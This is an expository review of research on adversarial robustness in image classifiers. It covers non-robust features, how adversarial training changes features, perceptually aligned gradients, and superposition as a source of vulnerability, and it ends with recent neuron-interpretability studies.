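A classifier that uses only $f_1$ is right on 90% of inputs, with or without an attack. To be right on all of them, a weighted sum of the two features must give $f_2$ more weight than $f_1$, so that $f_2$ outweighs $f_1$ when $x_1$ is misleading. But an attack gives $f_2$ the wrong sign on every input, so the accuracy of this weighted sum falls from 100% to zero. Adversarial training would avoid this by dropping $f_2$, which would lower ordinary accuracy by 10 points.

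### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

To test whether non-robust features make real networks fragile, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10. Nobody can edit such features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and record the robust network's representation of it in the last hidden layer.
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
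3. Adjust the second image's pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its representation is as close as possible to the dog's.
4. Label the result "dog".
5. Do this for every training image, then train a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way.

Any feature that the robust network does not use should come from the randomly chosen image, so it should carry no information about the label. As a control, the researchers rebuilt the images with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original test images, with attack budgets measured in the $L_2$ norm.

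| Training method and images | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

The third network was trained without any attacks, yet it withstood the smaller attack on almost half of the test images. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always produce a fragile network, and the features available in the training images greatly affect robustness. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the rebuilt images did not simply encode the filter's weights.

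The effect is partial, though, as the third network has 58% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at the smaller budget and 31% at the larger one. Some of the shortfall arises because rebuilt images differ from real ones. In one test at the smaller budget, robust accuracy was 62.49% on rebuilt test images and about 48% on the originals.

The experiment does much less to explain why the filter was robust in the first place, because it only passes robustness from one network to another through the images. Saying that the filter is robust because it uses robust features doesn't help much either, since the definition of a robust feature already includes an attack. That answer moves the question from the output to the last hidden layer, and we would still have to explain why the activations there remain informative under attack. It also cannot distinguish between Shi and colleagues'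 two digit classifiers, since the same useful features were available to both.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify real photographs:

1. Take a training image and choose a different target label for it.
2. Use PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 to perturb the image until an ordinary network gives it the target label.
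3. Store the perturbed image with the target label. A person would see a dog, for example, with the label "frog".
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, Ilyas and colleagues drew the target labels at random. In the other, they replaced each label with the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones, with a budget of 3. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

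| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give about 10%. The shifted version is more surprising because everything a person can see in its training images is evidence for the wrong label. A network that had learned from the visible dogs would call a real dog "frog". The CIFAR-10 network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of test images and the correct label to 43.7%, so it must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

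The pattern reversed when the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network. The new network gave the correct label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. Attacking the robust network evidently added few useful non-robust features to the images, which suggests that the robust network made little use of such features.

These results also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted images, and those that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

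*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea of non-robust features from everyday photographs to medical images. For a collection of organ scans, it compares maps of the pixels that most affect a robust network and a non-robust one, and finds the robust network's maps more anatomically meaningful.

### Objections and replies

With random labels, the new network could learn from robust features of the target class, because the perturbation might slightly strengthen them. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found that it could produce a small amount of test accuracy. It cannot explain the results with shifted labels, because there the robust features favour the wrong answer.

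Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by constructing adversarial examples that contain no useful features. A network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to real images, and they don't fool other networks. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but reply that as long as useful non-robust features exist too, networks will remain vulnerable unless training discourages them from using those features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls Nakkiran's kind of example an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one set of weights. Bugs matter for explaining a single network's robustness, because two networks could use the same features and still differ in robustness if one had more bugs.

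Goh and Nakkiran published their responses in the online journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, even the initially sceptical groups replicated and largely extended the findings.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether non-robust features are useful for anything except learning from labels. They built a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on each in four ways: on labels, by matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), by filling in hidden patches, and by removing added noise. To score the last three, they trained a linear classifier on the trained network's representations. They then divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791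 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. By contrast, the two kinds scored almost equally (0.854 and 0.823) in Ilyas and colleagues' tests, which used only labels.

Non-robust features also transferred poorly in the other direction. Those taken from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.71% when a network learned from labels. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, each specific to one way of learning.

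This narrows the original claim without refuting it. A non-robust feature's usefulness depends on the training method as well as on the photographs. But most image classifiers learn from labels, and for them non-robust features still predict the labels of new photographs, and an attacker can still reverse those features. They can also cause mistakes without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' mistakes to non-robust features.

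Li and colleagues also questioned the first experiment. They trained a network on images rebuilt using a robust network, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.93% at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. They treat this as evidence that the earlier robustness was partly illusory, but Ilyas and colleagues had reported only 21.85% at that budget. A stronger objection to the feature account is that robust features in the training images do not guarantee a robust network, because the result depends heavily on details of training. With the same rebuilt images, adding random flips, crops and colour changes raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 20.76%. Contrastive learning on rebuilt images gave a robust accuracy of only 0.23% under an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

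### How adversarial training changes the features

If adversarial training makes a network robust by changing its features, it could either replace them or alter them slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that it alters them slightly. They study a two-layer network whose inputs each combine only a few of many possible patterns. A weighted sum of those patterns' strengths determines the label.

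They prove that ordinary training gives many hidden units a large weight on one pattern and a tiny weight on nearly all the others. They call the tiny weights a dense mixture. An invented case with round numbers shows why the mixture is dangerous:

- There are 10,000 patterns at right angles to one another. Each input contains 25 of them, with strengths of +0.2 or −0.2, and the label is the sign of their sum.
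- Each pattern has its own unit, with a weight of 1 on that pattern and 0.0025 on every other.
- A unit outputs zero if its weighted sum is between −0.1 and 0.1. Otherwise it outputs the amount by which the sum goes past that range. The network adds up the outputs.

On an ordinary input, 25 units are active and each outputs about +0.1 or −0.1. The total is typically about 0.5 in size and never much below 0.1. The mixture has little effect, because the other 24 patterns together usually change a unit's sum by only about 0.002.

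Now an attacker changes the strength of all 10,000 patterns by 0.002. This perturbation has an $L_2$ length of 0.2, a fifth of the input's length. It moves each unit's sum by 0.002 through the main weight and by another 0.05 through the mixture. Across 25 active units the total moves by about 1.3, enough to reverse the label of almost any input. Without the mixture the total would move by only 0.05, which is too little to reverse any input's label.

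Every pattern is slightly correlated with the label, so gradient descent keeps adding a little of each to every unit, and the mixture builds up. The mixture hurts performance only on attacked inputs, so ordinary training leaves it in place and adversarial training removes it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training in their setting leaves almost no robust accuracy even with unlimited data, so overfitting isn't the cause. Neither is overlap between the patterns, which are at right angles to each other. Adversarial training then makes the network almost perfectly robust while changing the weights by only a vanishing fraction of their total size.

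Two deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. In a ResNet-34, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42%, while most units' weights kept nearly the same direction. The directions stayed close partly because adversarial training started from the ordinary network's weights.

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) reach a different conclusion from different assumptions. They divide an image into patches, a few of which contain a strong robust feature, such as a cat's ear, while many contain a weak non-robust one that looks like noise. Suppose one patch has a robust feature of strength 10, and 10,000 patches have a non-robust feature of strength 1. Early in training, a unit's response in their network grows with the cube of a feature's strength. The robust feature contributes $10^3=1{,}000$ and the non-robust one $10{,}000\times1^3=10{,}000$,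 so ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature.

With an $L_\infty$ budget of 1, an attacker can erase the non-robust feature from every patch but can only reduce the robust one from 10 to 9. Li and Li prove that adversarial training therefore suppresses the non-robust features and strengthens the robust ones. Their experiments on digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 agree with this.

The two theories disagree because they start from different data. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model all the patterns are robust, so the fragility must come from how the network combines them. Li and Li build non-robust features into the images. Neither proof shows which model fits photographs better. Still, a dense mixture could explain why a particular network is fragile. In the invented network, we can read the mixture from the weights without running an attack, and deleting it restores robustness. In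 a real network, someone would first have to identify the patterns.

### Why robust networks' gradients look meaningful

The gradient of a label's score with respect to the image has one number for each pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. This picture usually looks like noise for an ordinary network, but for a robust one it often shows the outline of the object. With a robust network, repeatedly changing an image along the gradient can also produce a crude picture of the chosen class. Researchers call gradients with these recognizable features perceptually aligned gradients.

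The earlier example with two features suggests a reason. A classifier with the score $f_1+1.5f_2=x_1+15x_2$ has the gradient $(1,15)$, which points almost entirely along the faint second number. Once adversarial training drops $f_2$, the gradient is $(1,0)$, along the prominent first number. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two bell-shaped clusters of data. In the worst case, adversarial training brings the gradient closer to the line between the clusters' centres.

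Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give a more general account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Realistic images fill a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and they model that part as a curved surface, or manifold. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it adds something like static. They call a network off-manifold robust if noise off the surface causes only a small share of the total change in its output.

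They prove that, for very small random noise, this share equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. Suppose the gradient is $(3,1)$ and only the first direction lies along the surface. The off-surface share of the squared length is $1/(9+1)=0.1$. If the noise has equal variance in both directions, the two directions contribute to the output's variance in the ratio 9 to 1, so the off-surface share of that variance is also 0.1.

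Robust training reduces a network's sensitivity in every direction, but to classify the training images, the network must stay sensitive to whatever distinguishes the classes. Its remaining sensitivity should therefore lie mostly along those directions, which would explain such gradients. In a picture of a bird, the network should be sensitive mostly to changes in the bird, not the background. Srinivas and colleagues found off-manifold robustness in networks trained with gradient penalties, with random noise and with PGD. The more off-manifold robust a network was, the more its gradients resembled those of a model that generates images. They also describe a regime of excessive robustness, in which training presumably removes some sensitivity to the object too.

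This explains the gradients' appearance better than the robustness. The theorem shows that two descriptions of a network are equivalent when noise is very small, but both describe proportions, so neither measures how fast the output changes. A gradient of $(300,100)$ has the same off-surface share as $(3,1)$, although the output changes 100 times as fast.

Robust networks' representations also keep human-readable information under attack. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict visible attributes from a classifier's representation. When an attack made an ordinary network call a painted bunting a herring gull, the predicted attributes changed from "red belly" and "blue head" to "white belly" and "white head". In adversarially trained networks, attacked images that still got the right label also kept the right attributes.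 This suggests that the layers before the output already resist the attack. But the result covers only images that the network classified correctly, so it doesn't show that the attributes caused the correct classification.

Some evidence suggests that meaningful gradients help cause robustness. Srinivas and colleagues cite work by Ganz and others in which training a network to have aligned gradients made it more robust. But that training may also have changed other properties of the network, as with the ImageNet networks trained with a gradient penalty.

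*Towards White Box Deep Learning* (Satkiewicz, 2024) shows by example that meaningful features are not enough to make a network robust. It describes a network of about 5,000 parameters that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. The network's main layer compares the image with eight learned shapes that people can recognise as parts of the digits. When this layer worked directly on the pixels, accuracy under attack was 0%, because an attack of size 0.3 can change every pixel by up to 30% of its range. Adding a layer that pushes each pixel towards "on", "off" or "undecided" raised accuracy under attack to about 86%, and another layer that checks each pixel's surroundings raised it to about 92% under AutoAttack. Random noise during training was also essential and accounted for about 62 points. The recognisable shapes made it easy to see why the first version failed, but the network became robust only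 when small changes in brightness no longer reached the main layer.

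## Overlapping features as a source of fragility

The effect of a small image change on one feature depends partly on how the layer stores its other features. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and activating one feature partly activates others. Several researchers have proposed this overlap as a major cause of adversarial examples. If they are right, a network could be robust because its features overlap little, or in harmless ways. Experiments on very small networks built to test the idea support it, but the evidence from ordinary image classifiers is indirect and conflicting.

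### How interference adds up

A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. If it stores $M>d$ features, some of their directions $v_1,\dots,v_M$ must overlap. For directions of length 1, the overlap of two features is the dot product $v_i^\top v_j$, which is 0 at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

If each feature $i$ has an activation of $a_i$, the layer's representation is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $v_j$:

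$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference, the false activation that other features cause because their directions overlap with $v_j$.

Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features. On an ordinary image, the target is absent and two of the others have an activation of 1, so the target's measured activation is $2\times0.05=0.1$. The network can remove this false activation by subtracting 0.2 and replacing negative results with zero.

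Now let an attacker change the activation of every feature by up to 0.1. Without any overlap, the target's reading could move by only 0.1. With the overlap, it can move by

$$0.1+100\times0.1\times0.05=0.6 .$$

The reading rises from 0.1 to 0.7, far above the 0.2 that the network subtracts. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically leaving interference of about 0.05. This fits the earlier finding that random noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

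The damage also depends on the attacker's budget. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.1 shared among all the features, the best attack would move the reading by only $0.1\sqrt{1+100\times0.05^2}$, or about 0.112. Real attackers change pixels rather than features, so the earlier layers determine whether 100 features can move at once.

The arithmetic resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, in which many small changes add up in a weighted sum. But overlaps, unlike the number of inputs, can differ between two networks of the same size, so they could explain why one is more robust than the other.

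### Toy models that compress their inputs

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can arise in ordinary training. Their toy model receives a list of feature activations $x$, compresses it into fewer numbers $h$, and tries to reconstruct the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, so the matrix $W^\top W$ contains all the overlaps.

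How many features a model stores depends on how sparse they are, that is, how often they are zero. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five features and two dimensions. When the features were rarely zero, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

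In a regular pentagon, each feature overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. If one feature is active alone with a strength of 1, its neighbours each have a reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes this, and ReLU removes the negative readings. But if both of a feature's neighbours are active, its reading is 0.62, and the bias removes only half of that. With independent features that are each active on a tenth of inputs, this happens on 1% of inputs, so it adds little to the average loss, but an attacker can cause it deliberately.

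Elhage and colleagues attacked their models with an $L_2$ budget of 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Geometry suggests why vulnerability follows this number. When feature directions of length 1 spread evenly through a space, one feature's squared overlaps with all the features, including itself, add up to the number of features per dimension. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the sum is 5. Leaving aside the bias and ReLU, an $L_2$ attacker can then move a feature's reading by $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times the budget.

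They also trained models against attacks. This reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as long as the inputs, a size they call unreasonably large. They were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain such examples without it.

### From toy models to robust ResNets

Gorton and Lewis (2025) took the idea further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, training 30 toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions and varying how often each feature was active, from always to one input in ten. Sparser features led to more superposition, which generally made the models more vulnerable to attack. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs being attacked, which complicates the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the trend.

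Next they trained new models on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. These models had fewer features per dimension than ordinary models at the same sparsity. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference in the ordinary model was about twice that in the robust one. So in toy models, superposition affects robustness and is itself affected by training for robustness.

Two results don't fit a simple count of features. Vulnerability dropped when the models stored features in opposite pairs, even though the features were already in superposition. And adversarially trained models were often more robust than their degree of superposition predicted.

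In a real classifier, nobody has a list of the features, so nobody can compute the overlaps directly. Gorton and Lewis turned to sparse autoencoders, the tool that Ladner and Althoff used to read GPT-2's internal state. A sparse autoencoder receives a layer's representation $h$ and computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i z_i\,d_i .$$

The directions $d_i$ form its dictionary, which has more entries than $h$ has dimensions. Training adjusts the dictionary and the other weights to minimise

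$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i| .$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activation. Suppose the dictionary consists of the pentagon's five directions, and $h$ has length 1 and points along one of them. The autoencoder could reconstruct $h$ from that direction alone, with a total activation of 1. It could also reconstruct $h$ perfectly from the two neighbouring directions, but each would need an activation of about 1.62, for a total of 3.24, so the penalty favours the single feature. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

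Gorton and Lewis trained this variant on ResNet-18s that were adversarially trained on ImageNet at different $L_2$ budgets. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' representations more accurately. More superposition should make reconstruction harder, so they concluded that the more robust networks have less of it, and they could think of no other explanation. However, the more robust networks' representations could also vary along fewer directions. If a layer's representations vary along only eight directions, eight active features can reconstruct them perfectly, however much the network's own features overlap.

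Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's features than ordinary images did. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. Interference would produce the increase under PGD, but so might any attack that creates an unfamiliar representation, since the autoencoder would then use more features to reconstruct it.

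### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

A stricter test is whether the overlaps predict which perturbation an attacker will find. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task to test this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input lists the amount of evidence for each of several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. Because the labeling rule is exact, the researchers can check whether a perturbation has changed the correct label or only the network's prediction.

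Suppose four classes share two dimensions, with the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The evidence for the classes is 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. Classes 1 and 3 have opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4, so the score for class 1 is $1.0-0.3=0.7$ and the score for class 2 is $0.8-0.3=0.5$. The network correctly predicts class 1.

An attacker may change each amount by 0.08. The table shows the attack that most favours class 2.

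| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Score before the attack | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Score after the attack | 0.54 | 0.66 | −0.54 | −0.66 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now outputs class 2. Half of the shift comes from classes 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to the choice between 1 and 2. Without compression, the scores could equal the evidence, and the same attack would leave class 1 ahead by 0.04.

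In general, let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the evidence and $w_c$ the direction that the network uses to score class $c$. The $L_2$ perturbation that most raises the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

In the example this gives $(-1,1,1,-1)$, the pattern of changes in the table. Stevinson and colleagues compared the directions given by the formula with the perturbations that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero.

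The network has no nonlinear units, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD follows gradients, so it should come close to the formula whatever the reason for the network's fragility.

Stevinson and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed. This result partly follows from the task, because a network whose scores match the evidence can change its answer only when the correct label changes too. But when they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. In another test, they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's evidence.

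The arrangement of the classes depended on the training data. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks made for one network fooled another. When a strong pattern in the data determined which classes appeared together, the arrangements were almost identical, and 98% of attacks transferred. Overlaps can therefore vary with the seed alone. Differences in overlap might explain the gap between Shi and colleagues' two digit classifiers, which differed only in their seeds, but testing this would require studying those networks' features.

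Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between the class directions to predict how each attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255.

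| Dimensions for the ten classes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images, per cent | 58.7 | 79.0 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| Average size of overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

With two dimensions, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects very well. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because any change in the ten scores comes from a change in only two numbers. The correlation also describes how successful attacks change the scores, not how often attacks succeed. With ten dimensions, attacks still succeeded, but the overlaps explained little about them.

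A network may have little effective space even without a narrow layer. In one set of transformers, weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions mainly used from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A layer that uses fewer dimensions can therefore have more interference. This complicates the evidence from ResNet-18s, because using fewer dimensions could also make a layer easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct.

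Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, for example, dense mixtures make a network vulnerable even though the patterns are at right angles to each other, and so not in superposition.

### When robust networks have more features

If superposition were the main cause of fragility, adversarial training should usually reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this on ordinary image classifiers in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* and found that adversarial training can either reduce or increase it.

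They measured superposition with a sparse autoencoder and entropy, a standard measure of how widely something spreads over a set of options. They ran many inputs through the autoencoder and calculated each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The number of effective features is

$$F=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i .$$

If four features each have a quarter of the activation, $F$ is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.18, because the layer mostly uses one feature. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons $N$ gives the amount of superposition. In a layer with two neurons, this ratio is 2 in the first case and 0.59 in the second. A ratio above 1 means that the layer has more effective features than neurons, so some must overlap. On 100 toy models, the ratio correlated at 0.94 with a reference value that Bereska and colleagues calculated from the models'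 weights.

Bereska and colleagues then applied adversarial training to networks of several sizes, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The number of effective features rose, to as much as double, when the networks had only two classes to separate, but tended to fall, by up to 60%, when they had ten. The effect also depended on width. Networks with a single layer of eight units lost features on every digit task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. This increase disappeared when they cut the network to a quarter of its width.

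They interpret this to mean that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to drop features. They also report exceptions, networks in which weak adversarial training raised the feature count but stronger training lowered it below its starting point.

These results rule out the claim that adversarial training always makes a network robust by reducing its number of features. They are weaker evidence against interference as a cause of fragility. If a layer with 512 neurons goes from 100 effective features to 200, the ratio of features to neurons rises from 0.20 to 0.39, but the layer can still represent all the features at right angles to each other. The measure also doesn't account for the angles between features, so a layer could gain features while its most harmful overlaps shrink.

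The count also depends on the autoencoder. With a weak penalty on activations, the count kept rising as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split single features into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing counts only when they were obtained with identical settings.

Their findings may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's results on robust ResNet-18s. Those networks had to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes, which leaves less spare capacity than separating ten does. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different measures and attacks.

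### Which features adversarial training drops

Where adversarial training does reduce superposition, it might do so by removing features that an attacker can easily manipulate. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tests this in the same toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6.0 to represent robust features, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones.

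Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four levels of sparsity. At the two highest levels, ordinary training kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it drops non-robust features, leaving fewer to store.

Much of this answer follows from the chosen sizes. At the highest sparsity, each feature is active on a tenth of inputs, with a value between 0.9 and 1 before scaling. A typical input has about three active large features, each with a value of about 5.7 after scaling. The average input length is about 9.4, and the attack budget is 10% of that, or about 0.94.

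A small feature never exceeds 0.2. On a typical input about seven of them are active, and their combined length is about 0.5, so the attacker can erase all of them without using the full budget. The full budget could lower one large feature only from 5.7 to about 4.8. Leaving out seven small features adds only about 0.25 to the squared error, while leaving out one active large feature adds about 32.

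Feature size does not fully explain why the network drops some features. Ordinary training kept the small features at high sparsity, so their size alone did not cause the network to drop them. Elimadi also trained models in which all 100 features had the same range, and adversarial training still dropped more features than ordinary training did. But Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels from the range where this happens consistently. A better test would use many feature sizes, some just below the budget and some just above, and check whether the cut-off moves when the budget changes.

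The model also has no labels, because its task is to reconstruct its input. Ilyas and colleagues defined non-robust features by how well they predict a label, and a faint pattern in a photograph can predict one very well. Dropping such a pattern could raise a classifier's error much more than dropping a small feature raises the error of Elimadi's model.

### Whether low superposition explains one network

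Finding that an adversarially trained network is robust and has less superposition than an ordinary one does not show that the lower superposition makes it robust. If adversarial training removes easily manipulated features, as in Elimadi's account, the network may be robust because those features are gone, and lower superposition may be a side effect of having fewer features to store.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change the overlaps in a trained network, leave its features in place, and measure its robustness again. Nobody has yet varied superposition directly in a large network, and Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to do it. The transformers with narrow layers come closest, but the narrowing affects only the class directions at the end of the network, and in the narrowest case it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 30 percentage points. Bereska and colleagues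 suggest building networks with activation functions that discourage superposition and then testing their robustness.

Even a successful experiment of this kind might show that the *amount* of superposition is the wrong thing to measure. In the earlier example, the target overlapped by 0.05 with 100 other features. Suppose that in a second network it overlaps by 0.1 with 25. The squares of the overlaps add up to 0.25 in both networks, so an $L_2$ attacker can move the reading equally far in each. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can move the reading by 0.6 in the first network and by only $0.1+25\times0.1\times0.1=0.35$ in the second.

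The arrangement also matters when two features have exactly opposite directions. Activating one gives the other a negative reading, which ReLU replaces with zero. An attacker can still use one feature to suppress the other, but can't use it to create a false activation. This may be why Gorton and Lewis saw vulnerability drop when their models formed such pairs. They suspect that differences in arrangement also explain why some adversarially trained models were more robust than expected from their superposition.

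A useful explanation of one network's robustness would identify particular overlaps between features and predict what happens when they change. This is partly feasible for the final layer, because researchers can read the class directions from the weights without running an attack, but in earlier layers they first have to find the features.

### Whether real networks are heavily superposed

All of this assumes that real networks contain a lot of superposition, and their final layers often must. A standard ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, and Stevinson and colleagues point out that the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 words and word fragments from 4,096 numbers. But recent studies of individual neurons have challenged the view that the inside of a network is an arbitrary mix of unrelated features.

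In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls superposition the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied much of the early evidence for it. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones.

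Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model, and counted the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately. By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of these have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the conclusion as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function or one far more important than the rest, although some were "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they had several unrelated functions. Owen Lewis is a co-author of the paper; he and Gorton had argued that superposition causes adversarial examples.

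Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John credited with writing a Gospel, so its contribution is the same even though the topics are unrelated. Facts are spread across many neurons, so changing a model's answer usually requires changing many of them, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

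The pattern may not become simpler as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of removing weak activations on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons to keep the loss within 2.9%, while the largest needed only 21.5%. But the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest for each word or word fragment.

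These findings weaken the case for superposition among neurons, but interference could still occur elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the shared vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues have 12 layers with 1,536 neurons each, and all 18,432 neurons write to a residual stream with only 384 dimensions. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, their output directions would have to overlap.

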